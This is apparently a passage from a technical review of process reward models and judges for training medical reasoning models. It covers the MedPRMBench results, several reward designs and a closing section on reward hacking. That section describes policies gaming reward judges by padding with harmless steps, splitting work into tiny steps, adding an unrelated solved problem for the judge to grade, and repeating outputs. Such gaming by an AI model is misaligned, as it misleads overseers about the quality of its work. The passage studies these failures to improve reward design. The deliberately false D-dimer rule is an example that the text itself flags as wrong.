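*MedPRMBench*, which a team at Alibaba released in April 2026 and later revised, applies most of these measures to medical reasoning. Each of its 6,500 test questions comes with one sound and one corrupted chain of reasoning, for a total of 113,910 labelled steps.

The developers took questions from seven medical datasets and kept those that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, got wrong in at least half of eight attempts. For 57% of the test questions, the sound reasoning chain came from a dataset of expert-written chains. For the rest, three large models took turns until one wrote a chain that ended in the right answer. The developers then marked which steps were prerequisites for later ones and which mattered for safety, and language models used these marks to insert one to three types of error into each chain. A program compared the two versions to find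 the steps that actually changed. The average corrupted chain has 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

In one corrupted chain, step 5 contains a made-up result for AFP, a tumour marker that nobody had measured. Steps 8 and 9 rely on that result, but the chain still reaches the correct diagnosis, an ovarian tumour called an immature teratoma.

The benchmark has 14 error types. The last column of the table below shows how often the developers' judge, described later, caught the steps that physicians assigned to each type.

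| Error type | What the corrupted chain does | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Adds a test or step that changes nothing | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | Uses the conclusion as its own evidence | 91.5% |
| Wrong medical fact | Contradicts current evidence or guidelines | 67.2% |
| Inconsistency | Contradicts an earlier step | 71.3% |
| Wrong context | Applies, say, an adult dose to a child | 81.0% |
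| Overconfidence | Asserts with certainty something the case contradicts | 86.3% |
| Missed safety check | Ignores a dangerous diagnosis, allergy or drug interaction | 68.8% |
| Invented information | Cites a finding that the case does not contain | 86.4% |
| Wrong sequence | Confuses the order of events or causes | 73.6% |
| Missing prerequisite | Orders a contrast scan, say, without checking the kidneys | 53.4% |
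| Distraction | Treats an irrelevant detail as important evidence | 95.5% |
| Dismissed alternatives | Insists on one treatment where several are reasonable | 96.8% |
| Wrong number | Alters a dose, unit or calculation | 97.5% |
| Narrow differential | Leaves out other plausible diagnoses | 84.9% |

The false D-dimer rule would count as a wrong medical fact, a type that this judge missed about a third of the time.

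Each corrupted chain also has a severity level of minor, moderate, major or critical. A fixed rule sets the level from the share of steps altered and the target step's importance to safety. The rule puts 97.3% of the test chains in the top two levels, and physicians did not rate the harm. The levels therefore do little to show whether a judge catches the errors most likely to hurt a patient.

Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the chains. One physician labelled each case, and a second checked almost every case. Two physicians independently labelled a sample of 1,000 cases and agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). Both saw the same proposed labels before giving their own, so their agreement may be somewhat inflated.

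The reviewers found mistakes in 12.2% of the supposedly sound chains (17.7% of the expert-written ones and 5.3% of the generated ones). Any method that inserts errors into text presumed to be correct may therefore be starting from text that already contains mistakes.

The last check is more questionable. The developers adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped the 1,600 cases (about 11%) that failed this vote. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 voted on corrections to the error labels, and both are also among the judges being tested. The vote therefore removed many of the cases on which physicians and models disagreed, which probably raises the models' scores.

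### How the judges scored

The main score, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising sound ones:

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{wrong}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{sound}}$$

A judge that accepts every step scores 38.5. The table shows selected results, all for corrupted chains. "First error flagged" is the lenient measure.

| Judge | Errors caught | Sound steps accepted | First error flagged | PRMScore |
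|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 83.0% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 83.4% | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.0% | 72.3% | 64.5% | 67.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (medical, 8B) | 39.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% | 57.9 |
| Meditron3 (medical, 8B) | 9.7% | 96.4% | 4.4% | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 89.9% | 39.0 |
| Med-PRM, as released | 83.8% | 39.9% | 65.8% | 56.1 |
| The benchmark's own judge | 75.7% | 95.2% | 92.3% | 86.6 |

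GPT-5.4 was the best of the 20 models that the developers prompted to act as judges. QwQ-32B caught more errors, and reached 89.9% for first errors, but only because it rejected nearly every step. Its PRMScore is about the same as that of a judge that accepts every step.

Even GPT-5.4's flags look less reliable outside the benchmark, where errors are rarer. Suppose it judges 100 steps, of which 10 are wrong. At the rates in the table, it would flag about 8 of the wrong steps and 23 of the 90 sound ones, so roughly three in four flags would be mistaken. In training, each mistaken flag would penalise a sound step. The real rate of mistaken flags may be lower, because the table measures acceptance of sound steps only in chains that also contain errors, and those errors may make a judge more likely to reject the sound steps around them.

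The released Med-PRM model did badly, rejecting 60% of sound steps. The "wrong solution" wording in its labelling prompt may have made it too strict. The test may also have put it at a disadvantage, because the benchmark's input format seems to leave out the retrieved documents that Med-PRM is meant to receive. The cut-off of 0.5 may also have been wrong for this model. Yun and colleagues used Med-PRM to rank rollouts, and a model whose scores are all too low can still rank good rollouts above bad ones.

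### A judge trained on the benchmark's own examples

The developers also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 6,870 further questions, built the same way as the test. Besides the results in the table, the judge found the first error in 89.0% of corrupted chains by the strict measure and wrongly flagged an error in 2.0% of fully sound chains.

This result shows that a small model can learn to detect these 14 kinds of inserted error. When trained without the physicians' corrections, the judge caught 70.1% of errors instead of 76.7% (averaged over three training runs), and false alarms in sound chains rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. Training on examples with missed safety checks, rather than the same number of similar examples without such errors, raised detection of that type by 20 points. It raised the overall PRMScore by only 0.6, so most of the benefit would not show in that score alone.

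The result cannot show how well the judge would detect mistakes a policy makes on its own. The same pipeline inserted the errors in the training and test sets, so the judge may have learned to recognise inserted errors specifically. The wording of a step helps identify these errors even without context, since a simple classifier that saw one step at a time, without the question or neighbouring steps, scored 67.6 on a matched set of steps, where guessing would score about 50.

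In another, more troubling experiment, the developers replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same dataset and left the reasoning unchanged, so that it no longer matched the patient. The judge gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. For the originally sound chains, the published figures imply a rate of about 98%, although reasoning about one patient is rarely sound for another. Some stability is reasonable, since a false statement about a drug is false for every patient and many chains restate the facts of the case. But the verdict also stayed the same for 96.6% of the steps whose fault was ignoring the patient's context. The judge's verdicts seem to depend much more on the reasoning than on the case, so a developer should not rely on them to detect that a policy has invented a finding such as the swollen calf.

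There is some evidence that the judge learned more than the style of its training data. Without further training, it scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in mathematics, up from 10.8 before its medical training. A Llama model trained on the same medical examples did slightly better on *MedPRMBench* (87.2) but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench, so a high score on the medical test doesn't guarantee that a judge will work elsewhere. A better test for a particular project is to run the kind of clinician check described earlier on the policy's own rollouts.

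### A judge that looks things up

Med-PRM receives its documents once, before it starts judging. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Med-TIV to search while it judges. It reads the question and the rollout, writes down what it needs to check, and queries a collection of about 24 million passages from research abstracts and medical textbooks. It then reads the top three results and either searches again or gives a verdict. The verdict is 1 if the whole rollout contains no errors and 0 if it contains any.

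In one Med-TIV example, a man loses some hearing a week after starting chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The policy attributes this to a taxane, a type of drug that stabilises part of the cell's skeleton. Med-TIV searches for the side effects of cisplatin, the usual drug for this cancer, confirms that it damages hearing, and identifies the correct option as the one describing how cisplatin acts on DNA. In effect, it answers the question itself and rejects the rollout because the policy chose a different option. This is a good way to catch a wrong answer, but it would not catch the D-dimer rollout, whose answer is right.

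The training signal has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning on rollouts from the Med-PRM dataset, using a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the rollout's overall label and its output is in the right format, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. The reward does not use step labels. In each of two rounds, the team used 20,000 rollouts, half labelled correct and half incorrect, and left out any on which all the judge's attempts received the same reward, since those provide no training signal under GRPO. They describe the overall labels as human-annotated, but in Yun and colleagues' account people labelled only 180 steps. If the labels mostly record whether the final answer was right, Med-TIV has learned to accept rollouts that reach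 the right answer through faulty reasoning.

To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model produce 32 rollouts per question, discarded those the judge rejected, and took a majority vote among the rest. The first row below uses a single rollout, and the second uses a majority vote among all 32.

| Method | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rollout | 61.0% |
| Majority vote, no judge | 66.4% |
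| MedS3 judge (no search) | 64.9% |
| Med-PRM judge (one search in advance) | 70.0% |
| Med-TIV judge (searches while judging) | 75.3% |

Med-TIV also outscored the two older judges on the other three benchmarks. It reached 72.1% on MedQA with four rollouts, while Med-PRM needed 32 to reach 70.0%, and the paper describes this as an eightfold saving. That figure counts only the compute used to produce the rollouts, but a judge that writes out its analysis and searches several times takes more compute to run than one that outputs a score.

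Med-TIV's advantage seems to come mostly from its training, and searching explains little of it. In a separate comparison, the same reinforcement learning without search brought MedQA accuracy to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. With a medical policy, the figures were 76.1% and 77.1%. One point is about 12 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, too few to be confident that search helped at all. These scores also differ from those in the main results, and the paper does not explain why. Zhang and colleagues report only the accuracy of the answers chosen, so it is unclear how many faulty rollouts the judge catches or how many sound ones it rejects. Running the judge on *MedPRMBench*'s sound and corrupted chains would be an obvious next test.

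### Using step scores to choose pseudo-labels

Developers can also use a judge when they have questions but no reference answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers each test question many times, then trains as if its most common answer were correct. That answer is a pseudo-label, a guess used in place of a known correct answer. If most attempts reflect the same misconception, training reinforces it.

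Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, replaced the plain vote with one weighted by Med-PRM's step scores. Each rollout gets the score of its worst step,

$$S_i = \min_t s_{i,t}$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the score of step $t$ in rollout $i$. A second formula turns this into a voting weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(S_i - \beta)}}$$

$\beta$ is the score that gets a weight of one half, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. The answer with the largest total weight becomes the pseudo-label. Rollouts that give this answer get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the policy.

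Suppose five rollouts on the embolism case end in a diagnosis of pneumonia, each with a lowest step score of 0.2, and three end in a diagnosis of embolism, each with a lowest step score of 0.9. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$, each pneumonia rollout has a weight of about 0.05 and each embolism rollout about 0.98. Embolism wins the weighted vote by 2.95 to 0.24, although pneumonia would have won a plain vote.

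A fourth rollout that reaches embolism through the false D-dimer rule might have a worst step score of 0.1. It would add almost nothing to the vote but still earn the full reward, because its answer matches the chosen label. The step scores affect the reward only by helping to choose that label. *MAPLE* is therefore outcome supervision with a better guess at the outcome, although the paper presents it as training guided by the reasoning process.

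The headline results also use Med-PRM after training, to pick the best rollout. With this selection, *MAPLE* scored 73.0% on MedQA, 66.0% on MedMCQA, 83.0% on DDXPlus and 85.2% on MMLU-Med. Using Med-PRM to pick from the untrained model's rollouts gave 71.4%, 63.0%, 79.0% and 78.7%. Ordinary TTRL scored 69.8%, 62.0%, 73.0% and 85.7%, so *MAPLE* beat it on all but MMLU-Med.

These differences are probably too small for the size of the tests. The paper does not give the number of questions, but its MedQA scores fit a set of 126, on which the lead over Med-PRM alone would be two questions. A plain majority vote after training shows what the policy learned, without the judge's help in picking answers. Scored this way, the trained policy got 68.25% on MedQA, the same as the untrained model, but gained 3 points on MedMCQA and 4 on DDXPlus. When Fan and colleagues replaced Med-PRM with the MedS3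 judge, the result was worse than ordinary TTRL on three of the four benchmarks, which is consistent with a weaker judge doing harm.

### The worst step or the average

Fan and colleagues chose the worst-step rule because one wrong step can invalidate a medical conclusion. The cost is that a judge has to be right about every step of a sound rollout. If it accepts each sound step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a sound chain of eight steps passes with probability

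$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

so the rule rejects about a third of entirely sound chains. A chain of four steps passes 81% of the time and one of twelve only 54%, so longer reasoning is again at a disadvantage. For 95% of sound eight-step chains to pass, the judge would have to accept 99.4% of sound steps.

In practice, a judge's errors are not independent, so this calculation can be far off. The benchmark's own judge accepted 95.2% of the sound steps in corrupted chains. By this calculation, about two-thirds of sound eight-step chains would pass without a false alarm. In fact 98% of the sound chains did, and they averaged more than eight steps. The judge's false alarms must be concentrated in chains that also contain real errors. Developers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on whole sound chains rather than calculate it from single steps.

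Averaging is less sensitive to false alarms than the worst-step rule, but it can hide a dangerous step. Suppose seven steps score 0.95 and the eighth, which starts full-dose anticoagulants without a scan, scores 0.05. The average is 0.84, so averaging ranks this rollout above a cautious, sound one that scores 0.80 at every step. The worst-step rule ranks the sound rollout higher because it compares 0.05 with 0.80. But if the 0.05 was a false alarm, the worst-step rule rejects a good rollout that averaging would have kept.

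*MedPRMBench* and *MAPLE* both use the worst-step rule without comparing it with averaging, so the evidence on which works better is indirect. When MedPRMBench's judge chose the rollout whose lowest step score was highest among 64 candidates, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by the same scores beat the majority vote in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but only one of these gains was statistically significant. Med-PRM has a far lower PRMScore, yet it beat the majority vote by 2.4 points with the same rule in Yun and colleagues' experiments. The benchmarks differ, but a likely reason is that Med-PRM learned from labels made with the correct answer in view, so its scores partly predict whether the answer is right. Finding wrong steps and picking right answers seem to be different skills, so testing how well a judge picks answers is probably a poor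 way to measure how well it finds wrong steps.

For clinical reasoning, the worst-step rule looks like the better default if the judge rarely flags a step wrongly in a sound chain. If it often does, a second judge could re-examine each flagged step, and the rollout would fail only if both judges reject the step. Two independent judges that each accept 95% of sound steps would pass a sound eight-step chain 98% of the time. But if each judge catches a dangerous step 80% of the time, both would catch it only 64% of the time, so steps that start a treatment or rule out a serious disease should probably fail on a single flag.

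## Turning judgements of reasoning into a training reward

To train a policy on a judge's verdicts, a developer must first turn them into numbers. GRPO needs an advantage for every token. A developer with one score for the answer and several for the reasoning can add the scores together, give each step its own advantage, or give a right answer no reward unless the judge accepts the claims behind it. Three medical projects have each tried one of these designs. The choice matters a great deal when a rollout correctly identifies an embolism but wrongly claims that a raised D-dimer proves a clot.

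### Adding a process score to the outcome score

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, used a weighted sum. Their method, Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), gives each rollout the reward

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy term is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. The reasoning term is 1 if the policy puts its analysis and conclusion in separate tagged sections and divides the analysis into an intuitive and an analytical part. It rises to 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the analysis. The consistency term is the share of the text that stays on task, which discourages the policy from switching to other languages. The maximum reward for a rollout is 12.

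These rules need no clinician time, but they reward only layout. A rollout that states the D-dimer rule in its analysis and refers back to it in its conclusion earns all 12 points, whether or not the rule is correct.

The weight of 10 also favours accuracy less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose two of five rollouts (the group size that Gu and colleagues used) have right answers, and one right rollout and one wrong rollout lack the reference back to the analysis. That omission loses half a point of reward, which lowers the right rollout's advantage by only 0.10. If all five answers are right and one rollout lacks the reference, its advantage is −2.0 and the others get +0.5, so the same half point makes a difference of 2.5. As a policy improves and more of its groups are entirely right, more of its training signal comes from layout.

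CRPO still produced better results than ordinary GRPO. Both versions started from a 3-billion-parameter model that had first been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. CRPO scored 53.1% on MedQA, 58.1% on MedMCQA and 16.1% on the harder MedXpertQA, compared with 51.1%, 48.9% and 12.6% for GRPO. Language models were also used to count the unsupported or invented claims in each response. On MedQA, the average was 0.76 per response with CRPO, 0.81 with GRPO and 0.69 in the untrained model. The CRPO model made more of these claims than the untrained model partly because its responses were longer, and it also made about twice as many accurate claims. For every 100 accurate claims, the untrained model made about 11 unsupported or invented ones and the CRPO model about 6. No clinician checked these counts, and Gu and colleagues say that human evaluation is still necessary.

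A developer could replace the layout rules with scores from a good judge. The supervisor agent in the later gene–disease case study has a mixed reward of this general kind. But whenever rewards are added together, a large enough reward for the answer can offset a low score for faulty reasoning.

### Giving each step its own advantage

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores steps by the principles of evidence-based medicine. Its policy answers medical exam questions using a search tool. Each step is one turn, in which the policy writes some reasoning and then either searches or answers.

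The criteria cover five stages. The policy should ask a clear clinical question, acquire relevant evidence, appraise what it finds, apply it to the patient and assess its own decision before answering. Clinicians helped draft 26 yes-or-no criteria, and a language model applied them to 300 of DeepSeek-R1's rollouts. An automatic procedure then merged criteria whose results had a correlation above 0.70, rewrote those that were inapplicable to more than 80% of rollouts, and removed those that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of rollouts met. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, three for each stage, and a medical expert made the final edits.

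Removing criteria that nearly every rollout meets makes sense for GRPO, which gets no training signal when all the scores are the same, but it is more doubtful for safety. If DeepSeek-R1 checked for drug allergies in 96% of its rollouts, the allergy criterion would be removed, even though a much smaller policy might often fail it.

A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scores each step only on the relevant stages. It scores the first step on its question, each search on its aim, and the final answer on self-assessment. It also scores any step that follows a successful search on how well that step appraises and applies the results. The judge receives the step and the passages the policy has just retrieved, but not the correct answer, so hindsight should be less of a problem than it was for Med-PRM's labels.

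The algorithm then compares steps that the policy took in similar circumstances. All the first steps for a question form one group. Later steps belong together if the passages retrieved before them are at least 80% alike. Within each group the algorithm subtracts the average score on each criterion, combines the results into one reward per step and normalises these rewards as GRPO does. The final advantage of step $k$ in rollout $i$ is

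$$A_{i,k} = A^{O}_{i} + 0.05\,A^{P}_{i,k}$$

where $A^{O}_{i}$ is the ordinary outcome advantage of the rollout and $A^{P}_{i,k}$ is the advantage of the step.

The weight of 0.05 is very small. In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts named the embolism and each had an outcome advantage of +1.73. Suppose the step with the D-dimer rule is the only bad one in a group of eight. Its step advantage is then −2.65, the lowest possible, and its total advantage is 1.73 − 0.05 × 2.65 = 1.60, so training still makes the false claim more likely. Even if seven of the eight rollouts are right, which gives each correct one an outcome advantage of only +0.38, the step score cannot make the total negative. The step score determines the direction of the update only when all eight rollouts are right or all are wrong, because the outcome advantage is then zero.

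Small adjustments can still add up over many updates. When a habit has little to do with whether the answer is right, the outcome advantage makes it more likely in some cases and less likely in others, while the step score shifts it in the same direction every time. This may explain why the step scores had a clear effect in the experiments. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3 model. In the last two columns, the model first imitated 15,900 DeepSeek-R1 rollouts that reached the right answer (supervised fine-tuning).

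| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, fine-tuned first | 4B, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Outcome reward only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Outcome reward plus one process score per rollout | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Outcome reward plus a process score per step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Adding step scores to outcome-only training produced gains of 6.8 and 4.7 points in the models without fine-tuning. The average of about 5.8 matches the paper's abstract, but the 10.8-point gain in its introduction does not fit the published results. After fine-tuning, step scores added only 1.1 and 2.1 points, probably because imitating a stronger model had already taught many of the same search habits. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller gains could be noise.

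More than half of the 4B model's gain over outcome-only training came from one benchmark of medical calculations, where its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. It gained an average of about 2.5 points on the other six, but its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5% on MMLU-Pro-Health, which was not in the training data. The smaller model improved on all seven benchmarks.

Giving the whole rollout a single process score helped little, and it made results worse after fine-tuning. An early search then gets credit or blame for how well the policy wrote its final answer several turns later. Zhang and colleagues also tried comparing similar steps while still giving each step the score of its whole rollout, which helped only slightly.

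The reasoning scores also rose. For the 4B model, the share of criteria met rose from 30.2% to 53.9% for acquiring evidence, from 26.1% to 48.5% for appraising it, and from 23.3% to 41.4% for applying it. For one question, the model had to count how many criteria for a systemic inflammatory response a patient met. The trained model searched for the exact thresholds, while the untrained model looked up the symptoms and treatment of a fungal lung infection.

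For self-assessment, however, the trained models met only 17.5% and 19.1% of the criteria, and DeepSeek-R1 met 14.6%. The wording of the criteria may partly explain these low scores. One criterion requires the policy to mention a trade-off. Another requires it to name a tempting diagnosis, find a clue against it and then drop it. A policy that correctly suspects embolism from the start fails this second criterion, while one that first proposes pneumonia and then withdraws it passes. Rewarding this could teach a policy to express doubts that played no part in its decision.

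Many of the other criteria also require a certain kind of sentence. One compares claims with the retrieved passages, but only claims that cite a passage, so a policy that asserts the D-dimer rule without a citation would not fail it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the judge that gave the rewards, apparently graded the results as well, since its scores in a separate comparison of judges match the published results for the trained 4B model. In that comparison, a newer Gemini model gave almost the same average score but agreed with Flash-Lite on only 80% of individual verdicts (kappa 0.52, and 0.41 for acquiring evidence). The comparison does not cover the untrained model, so it cannot confirm that the improvement would hold under a different judge. The paper also gives no reasoning scores for the outcome-only models, so it shows that step scores led to better answers than outcome-only training, but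 not that they led to better reasoning.

When Zhang and colleagues removed one stage's criteria from the reward, that stage's score usually fell the most. The drop was 8 to 9 points for every stage except asking the question. The policy clearly learned to meet the criteria it was rewarded for, but it is harder to say whether it also learned to reason better.

### Withholding credit for unsupported claims

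Outcome-only training can make a model's use of evidence worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources and write a summary of claims with citations before answering. After fine-tuning, 16.5% of its claims were fabricated, meaning they had no citation or the cited passages did not support them. Some of these claims may still be true statements from the model's memory. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward then raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of fabricated claims to 31.8%.

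One case involved a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had survived a heart attack. The outcome-only model retrieved one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then wrote from memory that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who trusted the summary would greatly overestimate the drug's benefit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar shortcut in models that work with images, which can ignore the image and invent plausible details.

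Chen and colleagues changed the reward so that a right answer earns credit only if every claim in the summary has support:

$$R = g\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

They call this property faithfulness, but it is grounding as defined in the first section. A small language model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, gives each claim a support score between 0 and 1. If a claim has several citations, it gets the score of the one that supports it best.

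| Term | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{acc}}$ | 1 for a right answer, otherwise 0 | Rewards accuracy |
| $g$ (the gate) | 1 if every claim scores above 0.7, otherwise 0 | Cancels the accuracy reward when any claim lacks support |
| $r_{\text{faith}}$ | The average support score if every claim passes, otherwise −0.5 | Encourages stronger support even after every claim has passed |
| $r_{\text{valid}}$ | The share of searches that return something relevant | Discourages unfocused searches |
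| $r_{\text{concise}}$ | Minus the number of searches divided by 8, but never below −1 | Discourages the policy from collecting many passages in the hope that one will fit |

Suppose the policy makes three relevant searches, diagnoses embolism and supports the diagnosis with five claims. Four of them score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88. The fifth says that a raised D-dimer proves a clot, cites a passage saying that surgery raises D-dimer, and scores 0.05. The gate closes, and the right diagnosis earns no accuracy credit. The reward is

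$$0 + 0.5(-0.5) + 0.2(1) + 0.1(-0.375) = -0.09$$

If the policy replaces the false claim with one that scores 0.90, the average support is 0.91 and the reward rises to 1.62. The next table compares these two rollouts with a third that also has an average support of 0.91 but reaches the wrong diagnosis. The middle column shows the reward with only the gate removed, which leaves a weighted sum.

| Rollout | Outcome only | Sum without the gate | Gated reward |
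|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, all five claims supported | 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Right diagnosis, one claim unsupported | 1 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| Wrong diagnosis, all five claims supported | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Without the gate, the right diagnosis with a false claim earns more than the wrong diagnosis with good support. The gate reverses this order. That is defensible if a doctor will check the cited passages, because accurate evidence makes a wrong diagnosis easier to catch, but it is harder to defend if nobody checks them.

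Chen and colleagues trained models with and without the gate, allowing an unusually direct comparison of gated and summed rewards. The last column below shows the F1 score for how well each model's claims match those that three physicians wrote for the same 800 questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Match with physicians' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
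| Outcome reward only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Sum without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

The gate reduced fabrication from 12.8% to 4.7% without lowering accuracy, but the size of the grounding reward, $r_{\text{faith}}$, seems to matter at least as much. When Chen and colleagues kept the gate and lowered the weight on $r_{\text{faith}}$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the match with the physicians' claims was only 65.3, well below the 74.2 that the sum achieved with no gate. A weight of 1.0 raised the match to 86.2, but the model hedged more and its accuracy fell to 74.1%. Removing either of the other two terms had a smaller effect. Without the reward for relevant searches, accuracy fell by 1.7 points and fabrication was 6.5%, and without the penalty on extra searches, fabrication was 5.8%.

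The grading is more independent than FaithMed's because GPT-5.5 graded the claims and a different model gave the rewards. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced similar fabrication rates (32.5% for outcome-only training and 5.2% for the gated reward). Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and found rates of 29.9% and 5.2%. This close match is odd because Chen and colleagues had deliberately added extra claims that GPT-5.5 had called fabricated to the sample, which should have pushed the physicians' rates well above the automatic ones. The physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of individual claims, which is better evidence that the grading was sound. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 15.2% of claims fabricated after fine-tuning, 30.5% after outcome-only training and 4.3% with the gated reward.

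Even at a rate of 4.7% per claim, about 21% of summaries with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim if the errors are independent. At the fine-tuned model's rate of 16.5%, about 59% would, so a strict gate would have withheld the accuracy reward from more than half of the rollouts at the start of training. A worse starting model might almost never pass the gate, leaving the policy very little accuracy reward to learn from. This is a good reason to fine-tune on well-supported examples first, as Chen and colleagues did.

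They also tested whether the models used the passages they retrieved, by replacing those passages with ones about other questions. The gated model's accuracy fell to 58.5% and the outcome-only model's to 69.4%. Chen and colleagues report these as drops of 16.6 and 5.2 points, but the sizes are approximate because the starting figures are averages from the full benchmarks, not results on the 800 questions in this test. The gated model's larger drop suggests that it relied much more on its evidence. It is also more likely than the outcome-only model to answer incorrectly when a search returns the wrong passages, so a hospital using such a model would need a reliable search system.

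On 1,000 simulated patient consultations, GPT-5.5 scored the gated model 64.5 out of 100 for safety, the outcome-only model 51.3 and the fine-tuned model 50.5. This suggests that the benefit extends beyond exam questions, though the scores rely on one model's judgement.

The reward's one large gap is that it checks the claims in the final summary but not the reasoning before them. A policy could use the D-dimer rule in its reasoning to arrive at embolism, leave the rule out of the summary and still receive the full reward. It could also omit an important caveat or repeat a source's incorrect claim without losing any reward.

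The check can also be too strict. A claim passes only if the results of a single search support it, but diagnosis often requires combining several findings. On borderline claims that needed one further medical inference, physicians accepted 82% and GPT-5.5 accepted only 68%. If the model that gives the rewards is equally strict, training will discourage some sound inferences and favour restating the sources.

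### How policies game process rewards

A policy can raise its process score without reasoning any better, which is known as reward hacking. This becomes more likely as training continues, because the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Pan and colleagues explain that the reward model then has to extrapolate, and that small changes in wording can alter its scores considerably.

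If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can increase it by adding harmless steps that don't advance the argument. Twelve harmless observations scored 0.9 each total 10.8, whereas a complete four-step argument with the same score per step totals 3.6. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) reports a version of this problem in mathematics. The PRM scored the opening steps, in which the policy thought about the problem, higher than the steps that tried to solve it, so the policy learned to write the opening without ever solving the problem.

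The remedy is to value each step by the lowest score from that step onward and to give steps after the worst one a value of zero, so padding adds no reward. Models trained this way matched the results of outcome rewards in about 30% as many training steps, while training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately. For the best model, rewards based on checked answers made up 10% of the training signal, which further reduced gaming of the reward.

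The remedy makes credit assignment harsher, though. In the earlier three-step rollout with scores of +0.5, −1.2 and +0.8, summing gave advantages of +0.1, −0.4 and +0.8. The strictest form of the lowest-score rule gives −1.2, −1.2 and 0 before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. The sound opening step receives the same penalty as the false D-dimer claim. Cheng and colleagues use a softened version, but it still penalises the opening step almost as heavily.

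*ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that raised their average step score by splitting simple operations into many tiny steps. A clinical policy could do the same by listing the pulse, the calf and the operation as separate steps. With one false step, the average is 0.75 over four steps and 0.90 over ten. When the developers divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy wrote its whole solution as one step. Some policies also added an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test fell almost to zero.

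Other policies exploit the reward by repeating themselves. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards for written critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retrying its work can simply run the same test several times. It adds automated checks, such as whether the agent has repeated a command or run one that does nothing. These checks can only deduct points, so the policy can't earn extra reward by trying to satisfy them. A medical system could use similar penalties for repeated searches or copied paragraphs.

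The medical designs are open to different kinds of gaming. CRPO's policy can refer back to any analysis, true or false. FaithMed compares each step with similar steps and does not add up their scores, so padding brings little direct benefit, but the policy can still benefit from staged self-correction and perfunctory mentions of trade-offs. Each extra claim is another chance to fail MedAgent-R1's gate. The obvious way to game it is to write fewer and vaguer claims, but this does not seem to have happened. After training, the claims matched the physicians' more closely and contained slightly more medical terms per sentence than the outcome-only model's (2.3 against 2.1). Chen and colleagues also found little sign that the policy copied its sources word for word or wrote its searches to fit an answer it had already chosen.

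### Do these designs answer DeepSeek's objections?

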